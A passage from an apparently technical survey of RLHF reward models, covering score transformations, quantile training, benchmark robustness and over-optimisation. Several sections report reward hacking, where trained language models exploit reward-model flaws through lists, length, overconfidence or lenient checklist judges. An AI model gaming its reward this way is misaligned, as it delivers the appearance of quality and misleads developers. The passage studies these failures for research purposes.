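Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that people prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and log(0.999/0.001) = 6.91 points above the reference. The gap is 2.31, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response by e^2.31, or about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would barely notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward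 model probably can't measure it reliably.

In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses to the prompt would fall below. They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with many different penalty strengths.

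Models trained on transformed scores won more comparisons than models trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two automated judges. They also used fewer of the shortcuts that had raised the raw scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid step made no difference, as the theory predicts. Using the log-sigmoid step without the reference made the results worse.

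In a later comparison, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had less success with it. They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to the starting model's, correcting for length. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Scores used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.10% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | 47.56% |
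| Rescaled using the lowest and highest scores so far | 66.98% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.81% |

The log-sigmoid-centred version prevented the collapse caused by raw scores, but it still ended slightly below the starting model. The best method, from Fu and colleagues, drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref). Both versions flatten out for very good responses, but only Fu and colleagues' version also flattens out for very bad ones. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. With β = 1, the log-sigmoid version multiplies the odds of the first over the second by ten, while the version without the logarithm changes them by less than 1%.

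Some of these gains may come from the scale of the scores. Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores is roughly an affine change, so at the optimum it acts mainly like a change in penalty strength. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also improved the results with raw scores. Some of the gains probably also come from the training process. Large scores disrupted the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training, and the gains were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

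### Adding up several reward models

Developers often want responses that are good in several ways, and they can add up the scores of separate reward models to choose among them. The sum depends on the gaps between each model's scores, so transforming one model's scores can change which response comes first, even in best-of-n. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0 and 1. The sums are 2 and 1, so A wins. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 3 makes the sums 2 and 3, so B wins, although neither model's ranking has changed.

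Wang and colleagues say that a response should be good on every objective, so they add up its log-sigmoid-centred scores. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every objective. This holds only if, for a given response, whether people judge it helpful is independent of whether they judge it harmless.

In one example, people prefer a response to the reference 90% of the time on both objectives. They prefer another response to the reference 45% of the time on the first objective and 99% on the second.

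| | First response (0.9, 0.9) | Second response (0.45, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores relative to the references | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Chance of being good on both | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.446 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them wouldn't favour either response. With transformed scores and β = 1, training raises the odds of the first response relative to the second by a factor of 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8. The independence assumption has little effect on this factor. Whatever the relationship between the judgements on the two objectives, the chance of being good on both is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the first response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second, so the factor is between 1.8 and 2.0.

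In the 2024 experiments, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both in KL-regularised training and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Transforming a single reward model's scores while keeping their order can't change which response wins best-of-n, so the improvement there must come from how the two scores combine. The developer still has to set priorities, because a lower reference for one objective makes its score flatten out sooner and shifts optimisation toward the other.

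### Training on quantiles

Another option is to discard the gaps between scores before training. A quantile score replaces a response's score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. If four equally likely responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9, their quantile scores are the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any transformation that preserves the order of the original scores leaves the quantile scores unchanged.

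Amini and colleagues used this to train a language model that imitates best-of-n, so that users get a similar result from a single sample. Their simplified objective is to maximise

(n − 1) × average of log F − KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where F is the share of the starting model's responses with a lower score. This has the same form as KL-regularised training, with log F as the score and β = 1/(n − 1). They tested the method by training GPT-2, an early and small language model, to write positive film reviews. For each training method, they looked for the runs with the best trade-off between performance and distance from the starting model. In each of two comparisons, the new method accounted for half of the best runs, while ordinary KL-regularised training on raw scores accounted for 4% in one and 33% in the other.

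The developer still has to choose a function of the quantile, such as log F, and *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best choice depends on how people will use the trained model. If users get a single sample and success means beating the starting model's response, the quantile itself is the right score. If users get the best of four samples, the top of the range matters more, and a steep function such as e^(10 × quantile) works better. If someone seeking a harmful response can sample repeatedly and keep the worst one, the developer should penalise the lowest quantiles most, for example with −e^(−10 × quantile).

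Balashankar and colleagues estimated the quantiles from 100 sampled responses per prompt. With best-of-n, their method improved win rates over the best existing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. When an attacker picks the worst response, it improved win rates for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model judged which responses won, and it agreed with human choices about 77% of the time.

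Matrenok and colleagues use quantile scores to simplify training. The constant Z in the formula for the optimum is normally very hard to estimate, because rare responses with very high scores dominate it. They calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10^40 samples if the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. Quantile scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). With β = 0.1, training then raises the probability of a response only if it scores higher than about 77% of the starting model's responses.

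They also prove that the choice of function stops mattering as β gets small, provided the function is a smooth, strictly increasing function of the quantile with a finite value and a non-zero slope at 1. As β shrinks, almost all of the new model's probability moves to the top of the quantile range, where the function is close to a straight line. The only remaining difference between two such functions is their slope, which acts like a change in β. Once the developer adjusts β for the slope, the KL divergence between the two optimal models shrinks at least in proportion to β.

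The quantile and its logarithm have the same slope at 1, so they need no adjustment. The table compares how much probability the optimum for each gives to the top responses.

| β | Part of the range | Share with the quantile | Share with its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top half | 62% | 75% |
| 0.1 | Top tenth | 63% | 69% |
| 0.01 | Top hundredth | 63% | 64% |

This doesn't contradict *InfAlign*, because e^(10 × quantile) bends so sharply that it is close to a straight line only in the top few percent, and β has to be much smaller before the result applies. Real training also doesn't reach the optimum, and in preliminary experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

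In chat tests with two starting models and two datasets, their method's length-corrected win rate was 0 to 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best of three common alternatives. On programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7% of the test cases, compared with 30.2% for the best alternative.

Quantile scores have a drawback that these tests don't measure. They have the same spread for a prompt where the worst response is dangerous as for one where the responses differ only in style. So the medical correction in Whitfill and Slocum's example would count no more than a small improvement in wording.

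### Is learning the order enough?

Sun and colleagues' claim holds for best-of-n and for training on quantile scores. It also holds for training without a penalty if the language model can learn the best response to each prompt separately. It fails for KL-regularised training on raw scores, average scores, sums of several reward models, and totals over several steps.

Their experiments couldn't have revealed these failures, because they evaluated every reward model with best-of-500, which ignores the gaps between scores. They compared the Bradley-Terry model with a simple classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison without looking at the other response. Another reward model supplied the preference labels, with errors added. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with noisier labels. This result is useful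 for best-of-n, but it doesn't show that the classifier's scores would work as well in KL-regularised training.

Their definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't rank against each other. They suggest having annotators compare responses across prompts, which improved the results most when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. The simulated annotators could do this easily because they had a score for every response, but people may find it harder to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax.

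The table shows what each kind of change does when it applies to all scores alike.

| Use of the scores | Monotone transformation | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, pair accuracy, rank correlation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Keeping the top-scoring share of a dataset | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training on quantile scores | No effect | No effect | No effect |
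| KL-regularised training on raw scores | Changes the optimum | No effect | Same as dividing β by that number |
| Log-sigmoid-centred training | Changes the optimum | No effect | Changes the optimum, and adjusting β doesn't undo it |
| Comparing average scores | Can reverse the result | No effect | No effect on which is higher |
| Best-of-n with a sum of reward models | Can reverse the result | No effect | No effect, unless only some of the models change |
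| Choosing the path with the highest total | Can reverse the result | Can reverse it if paths differ in length | No effect |

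## How well do rankings carry over to other kinds of prompt?

Transforming a reward model's scores can leave its within-prompt rankings intact, but a new subject, wording or language can make those rankings wrong. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test of reward models, covered chat, reasoning and safety prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in the language models trained with them. More recent tests use harder prompts or change one aspect of the input at a time.

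### Accuracy across domains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. In most domains, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

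Three of the six domains are factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The precise instructions domain adds a rule to the prompt, such as answering without the letter u. The focus domain contrasts a relevant response with ones that answer a slightly different question. The ties domain uses prompts with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The table gives four models' results in percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

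| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 82.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 75.8 |

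Much of the spread within a column arises because some domains are harder than others. In the precise-instructions domain, all four responses come from the same language model and only one follows the added rule, so general quality doesn't help identify the correct one. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models caught factual errors more easily when a language model had been asked to make them.

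The order of the models within each row suggests that they differ in more than overall ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash are the two best of the 21 leading models on mathematics and the two worst on focus.

### Does the best model on one benchmark stay the best?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark ranking. Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 17 reward models with their scores on four other tests and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. But they had deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed preferences. Those three ranked at the bottom of every test except the one measuring people's preferences between chatbot responses, where one of them scored about as well as the normal models. Without these three models, the correlation between the published scores is 0.78 for RM-Bench, another benchmark with right and wrong answers,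 and 0.46 for the test of people's preferences. These lower correlations are more relevant to a developer choosing among reward models that all work.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for the cases on which reward models disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, school mathematics and coding. A language model had rewritten the prompts into harder versions, partly so that the reward models would not have seen them in training. Each prompt got five responses from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and responses y₁ and y₂,

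disagreement = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|

If reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.3 and reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, their disagreement is the difference between the two score gaps, |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers kept the ten cases with the most disagreement and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. A reward model won a case if it agreed with Claude and the other model did not. Seven of the ten reward models are also among the leaders on RewardBench 2.

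| Reward model | RewardBench 2 average | Agreement with Claude on contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |

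The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about −0.3, and the top model on RewardBench 2 comes last of the ten in the new test. Chance doesn't explain this, since five runs with different prompts and responses gave nearly the same ranking. Claude also agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 contested cases.

However, a reward model with a 25% agreement rate isn't necessarily wrong about three-quarters of ordinary prompts. When two reward models favour opposite responses, only one can agree with Claude, so the rates must average about 50% across the ten models, and they do. The selection also favours cases where at least one model has an unusually large gap between its scores, and such cases may be rare in practice.

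Some of the disagreements are about taste. In one published case, the prompt asks what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth. Claude chose the fuller one, while a Skywork reward model scored the more concise one higher. Users could reasonably prefer either.

### Changing only the surface

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the pairs in RewardBench, none of which should affect which response is better. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. Others are adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. The paper tests ten leading models from December 2024. Seven are classifiers with 3 to 27 billion parameters that output a score, and three are language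 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters that choose between two responses.

All ten models lost accuracy on the changed pairs, and some of the changes pushed models below 50%. The clearest case is in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, although the mathematics had not changed. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

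Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model from a Llama 3 language model and measured its average loss of accuracy in each domain. The last column shows the results for a version with extra training on paraphrases.

| Prompts | Original pairs | After the changes | Drop | Drop with paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
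| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard version's score by 5 to 12 points, depending on the domain. This is the most worrying result because users reword things all the time, whereas people rarely add misleading comments to code by accident. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few of them may have changed the meaning.

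*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models on ten surface changes. It measured confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the better response, before and after each change. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.5. Confidence can fall from 90% to 85% without changing the ranking, so the effect size does not measure a drop in accuracy.

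On chat prompts, translating the responses into another language significantly lowered confidence for 22 of the 26 models, and replacing key words with synonyms did so for 20. Typos in the prompt affected 11 models, Markdown formatting in the responses 9, and longer versions of the responses only 4. The leader on RewardBench 2 had effect sizes of 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. Four models showed no significant drop at all, but they aren't necessarily accurate, because a reward model that gives both responses similar scores has low confidence to begin with.

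The two studies seem to disagree about mathematics and code. Zang and colleagues found reward models steadier there than on chat and safety prompts, while Wu and colleagues found their largest drop on reasoning prompts. This is probably because Wu and colleagues designed some of their changes specifically for mathematics and code, including the swapped answer formats, while Zang and colleagues used the same ten changes in every domain.

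*M-RewardBench* (2024) translated test pairs into 23 languages and found that reward models performed significantly worse outside English. They did better in languages with more available text and better translations, so some of the gap may come from flaws in the translated test. *mR3* (2025) describes the gap as still open. According to *Relic* (2025), nearly all open reward models are trained on comparisons in a few widely used languages, which would leave them little basis for ranking responses in others.

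Rewording doesn't always change reward models' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that these preferences persisted after paraphrasing in a test where the better response was the one that met a particular user's requirements. Rankings are probably more stable when the responses differ in something definite, such as whether they meet a requirement.

### How a useful feature becomes misleading

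A reward model can lower its training loss by using a surface feature that correlates with preferred responses, even if nobody cares about that feature. Annotators picked the longer response in 56% to 63% of comparisons across several open datasets. Suppose the share is 60% and the model can detect only which response is longer. Its loss is lowest when it scores the longer response log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher, which predicts a 60–40 split. The average loss is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 for scoring both equally, so training pushes the model towards favouring length.

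If a developer uses this reward model on prompts where people pick the shorter response 60% of the time, its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% and its average loss rises to 0.754, which is worse than if it had ignored length. A reward model could learn to favour agreement with the user in the same way, because users are right about most of what they say and so agreeing with them is usually correct. When a prompt contains a mistake, that preference would favour the wrong answer.

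A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a reward model favors length itself, because longer answers are often more complete. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), for example, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.34 between length and score in an ordinary reward model. Separating style from substance requires varying the style while keeping the content the same.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench in *Patterning in Practice*. For each prompt, this benchmark has a right and a wrong response, and a language model has rewritten them so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. That gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the richer style in three, the wrong response has it in three, and the styles match in three. The researchers trained a reward model on 74,508 response pairs,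 starting from Gemma 2 9B, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Prompts | Richer style on the right response | Same style | Richer style on the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Requests to refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Sensitive requests to answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
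| Overall | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

Accuracy fell by 45 points overall when the richer style moved from the right response to the wrong one. The reward model then ranked the wrong response first at least 70% of the time on chat, code and mathematics prompts. A short rewrite can lose useful detail, which might justify a lower score, but hardly a score below a wrong answer's. When both responses had the same style, the model was barely better than chance on code. If other reward models are similar, this near-chance accuracy might also explain why Zang and colleagues found confidence on code so steady.

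Style may also have affected the results on Luo and colleagues' contested cases, where the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models all finished in the bottom four. These models were trained on 26 million selected pairs and are unusually resistant to length and formatting bias, so a judge that favours fuller answers might penalise them for that resistance.

### What improves accuracy on other prompts?

Malik and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training data by training reward models from the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on each of two collections of comparisons and on both together.

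| Training data | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 63.5% | 74.3% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 62.3% |
| Skywork | 66.7% | 62.9% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 60.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 73.3% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 57.9% |

The two collections helped in different domains, and combining them kept most of both advantages, though mathematics got slightly worse. The combined set has about 350,000 pairs, compared with 270,000 and 80,000 in the separate collections, so the gain could come from quantity as well as variety. The Tulu collection's advantage on factuality may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in that collection and also helped label the factuality test. Each row is the best of several training runs, which favours settings that the researchers tried more often.

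Adding difficult cases to the training data has mixed effects. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of their contested pairs, and its average on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. The model gained 4.5 points on mathematics but lost 5.4 on focus.

Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's loss on each of the three style conditions. They then reweighted the pairs to reduce the influence of style and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong response had the richer style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the right response did. On chat prompts, accuracy ended up between 65% and 75% in all three conditions, so style hardly mattered any more. The correction had no effect on code prompts.

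It also lowered accuracy on sensitive requests that deserve an answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% when the right response had the richer style. For these requests, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal. The researchers traced most of the loss to a small group of training pairs in which a short refusal had lost. Because the model learned less from pairs with long winners, it also learned less about when a refusal is unhelpful. The improvements may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result. On RewardBench 2, the average fell by 1.4 points.

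**Training on paraphrases.** Wu and colleagues trained their reward model on ratings and added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

This roughly halved the drop on chat prompts and helped against changes that the training had not included, such as typos and irrelevant text, but it lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. After the changes, the new version was more accurate than the standard one on chat and reasoning but about 2 points less accurate on safety, perhaps because the training data contained no safety prompts.

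With both collections of training data, going from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the 70B version raised Malik and colleagues' average from 72.8% to 76.1%. Starting from the instruction-trained 8B model instead of the raw one made a bigger difference, raising the average from 64.9% to 72.8%. In mathematics, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6%, ahead of the 70B Llama's 69.9%. The researchers tried fewer training settings for the large models, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

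The mix of language models that wrote the test responses can also skew comparisons between base models, because reward models rank text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do. Malik and colleagues used responses from 20 models to limit this effect.

Model size seems to help less against surface changes. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in small and large models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that score robots' actions from images. Two small dedicated reward models gave more consistent scores than the general models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

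A language model that judges by generating text can reason about the responses first, which a classifier can't. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.8% in mathematics, and the best classifier got 77.6%. Gemini is also much better at mathematics than the small language models inside most classifiers, so the gap may not be due to reasoning. Malik and colleagues had each judge both pick the best of four responses and rate each one from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better. Ratings often produced ties. *RRC* (2026) therefore uses such judges only to rank responses and reports more accurate reward signals on six benchmarks.

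Zang and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison because they tested both the language model Qwen3-8B as a judge and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier built on it. The judge was steadier under translation (effect size 0.14, against 0.44 for the classifier) and synonym substitution (0.11 against 0.35). When responses became longer or gained Markdown formatting, only the judge lost confidence significantly. The comparison is imperfect because the two learned from different data, and a judge that is less confident to begin with has less room to lose confidence.

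## Does the ranking hold once a model is trained against it?

Optimisation changes which responses a reward model ranks, even when the prompts stay the same. Annotators mostly compare ordinary responses, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring ones. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If developers optimise too hard, the scores keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

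### How selection favours errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. On average, half of that score is error, so the selected response has an average true quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 if it had been selected by true quality.

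Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of 0 is

average quality at a given score = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The reward model exaggerates the gain, but responses with higher scores are still better on average. As long as that is true, a larger n can't lower average quality, because it only raises the top score. Normally distributed noise therefore can't explain a fall in quality.

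Quality falls if the very highest scores go to bad responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a score of 10, though its quality is −5.

| n | Chance that the samples include an exploit | Average quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 1.26 |
| 128 | 12% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

Pair accuracy would barely reveal the flaw, since only 0.2% of random pairs contain an exploit. Other kinds of error produce different curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

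### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

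best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The researchers chose the gain formula using n up to 1,000, and it still worked when they tested it up to 60,000.

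Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

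They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on test data hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Because the gold model defined quality, the experiment couldn't measure errors in what people say they prefer.

### What newer experiments found

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the possible gain is at most

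σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, which gives the limit from the data. The limit from K applies because a language model that stays close to its starting version can't concentrate on only the best responses.

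The formula suggests that developers should increase the allowed divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that, further optimisation adds risk without increasing the possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. The peak gain closely followed √(log M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalise, so the limit may not apply to them exactly.

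**A more accurate reward model can train a worse writer.** In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on test pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges' choices were used to train a story-writing model, the answer-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons.

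When the judge and writer each had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while the writer trained against the answer-only judge peaked at 961. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, based on the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The gold judge also gives only answers, so it may share some errors with the answer-only judges, and a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible for the gap.

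**Grading against a checklist has the same problem.** Some developers have a language model grade responses against a list of criteria instead of using a trained reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to a separate medical benchmark. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%.

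Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the checklist at each step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the decline.

A stronger judge helps more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

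But a strong judge can't correct a bad checklist. Even with a stronger judge during training, models grading with the checklist preferred the trained model, while models grading without it preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Developers can collect comparisons of responses from the optimised model and retrain the reward model with them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with very small models. Over-optimisation decreased, and keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest. But gains were small after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained.

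*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a worse result for a reward model trained only to predict an expert model's scores. Each round of retraining brought the reward model back into agreement with the expert, but over-optimisation returned within 200 steps.

### What ensembles can and can't repair

Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble helps more when the models make different errors. In the earlier example, quality and error both had a variance of 1. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the error variance to 0.2 and raise the quality of the best-of-16 response from 1.25 to 1.61. If half of each model's error variance came from an error that all five share, the quality would be only 1.40, and adding more such models could not raise it above 1.44.

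Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models often chose different responses as the best of 16, and that the models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. The Spearman correlation between their rankings of new responses fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

They then combined five reward models at a time. In best-of-n selection of text summaries, a single reward model's choice beat the starting model's response 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining seeds reached 90%. To stop prompt offsets from distorting the median or lowest score, they added a loss term that kept the scores for each pair near zero.

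Ensembles did not fix errors that every member made. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, and became shorter and included fewer numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The members agreed in these cases, so penalising disagreement would not have helped.

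### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers can try to remove such a bias, for example by subtracting a length penalty, as the *Rufus-Air* recipe does. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that this can make the language model exploit a different bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response.

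| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers longer.

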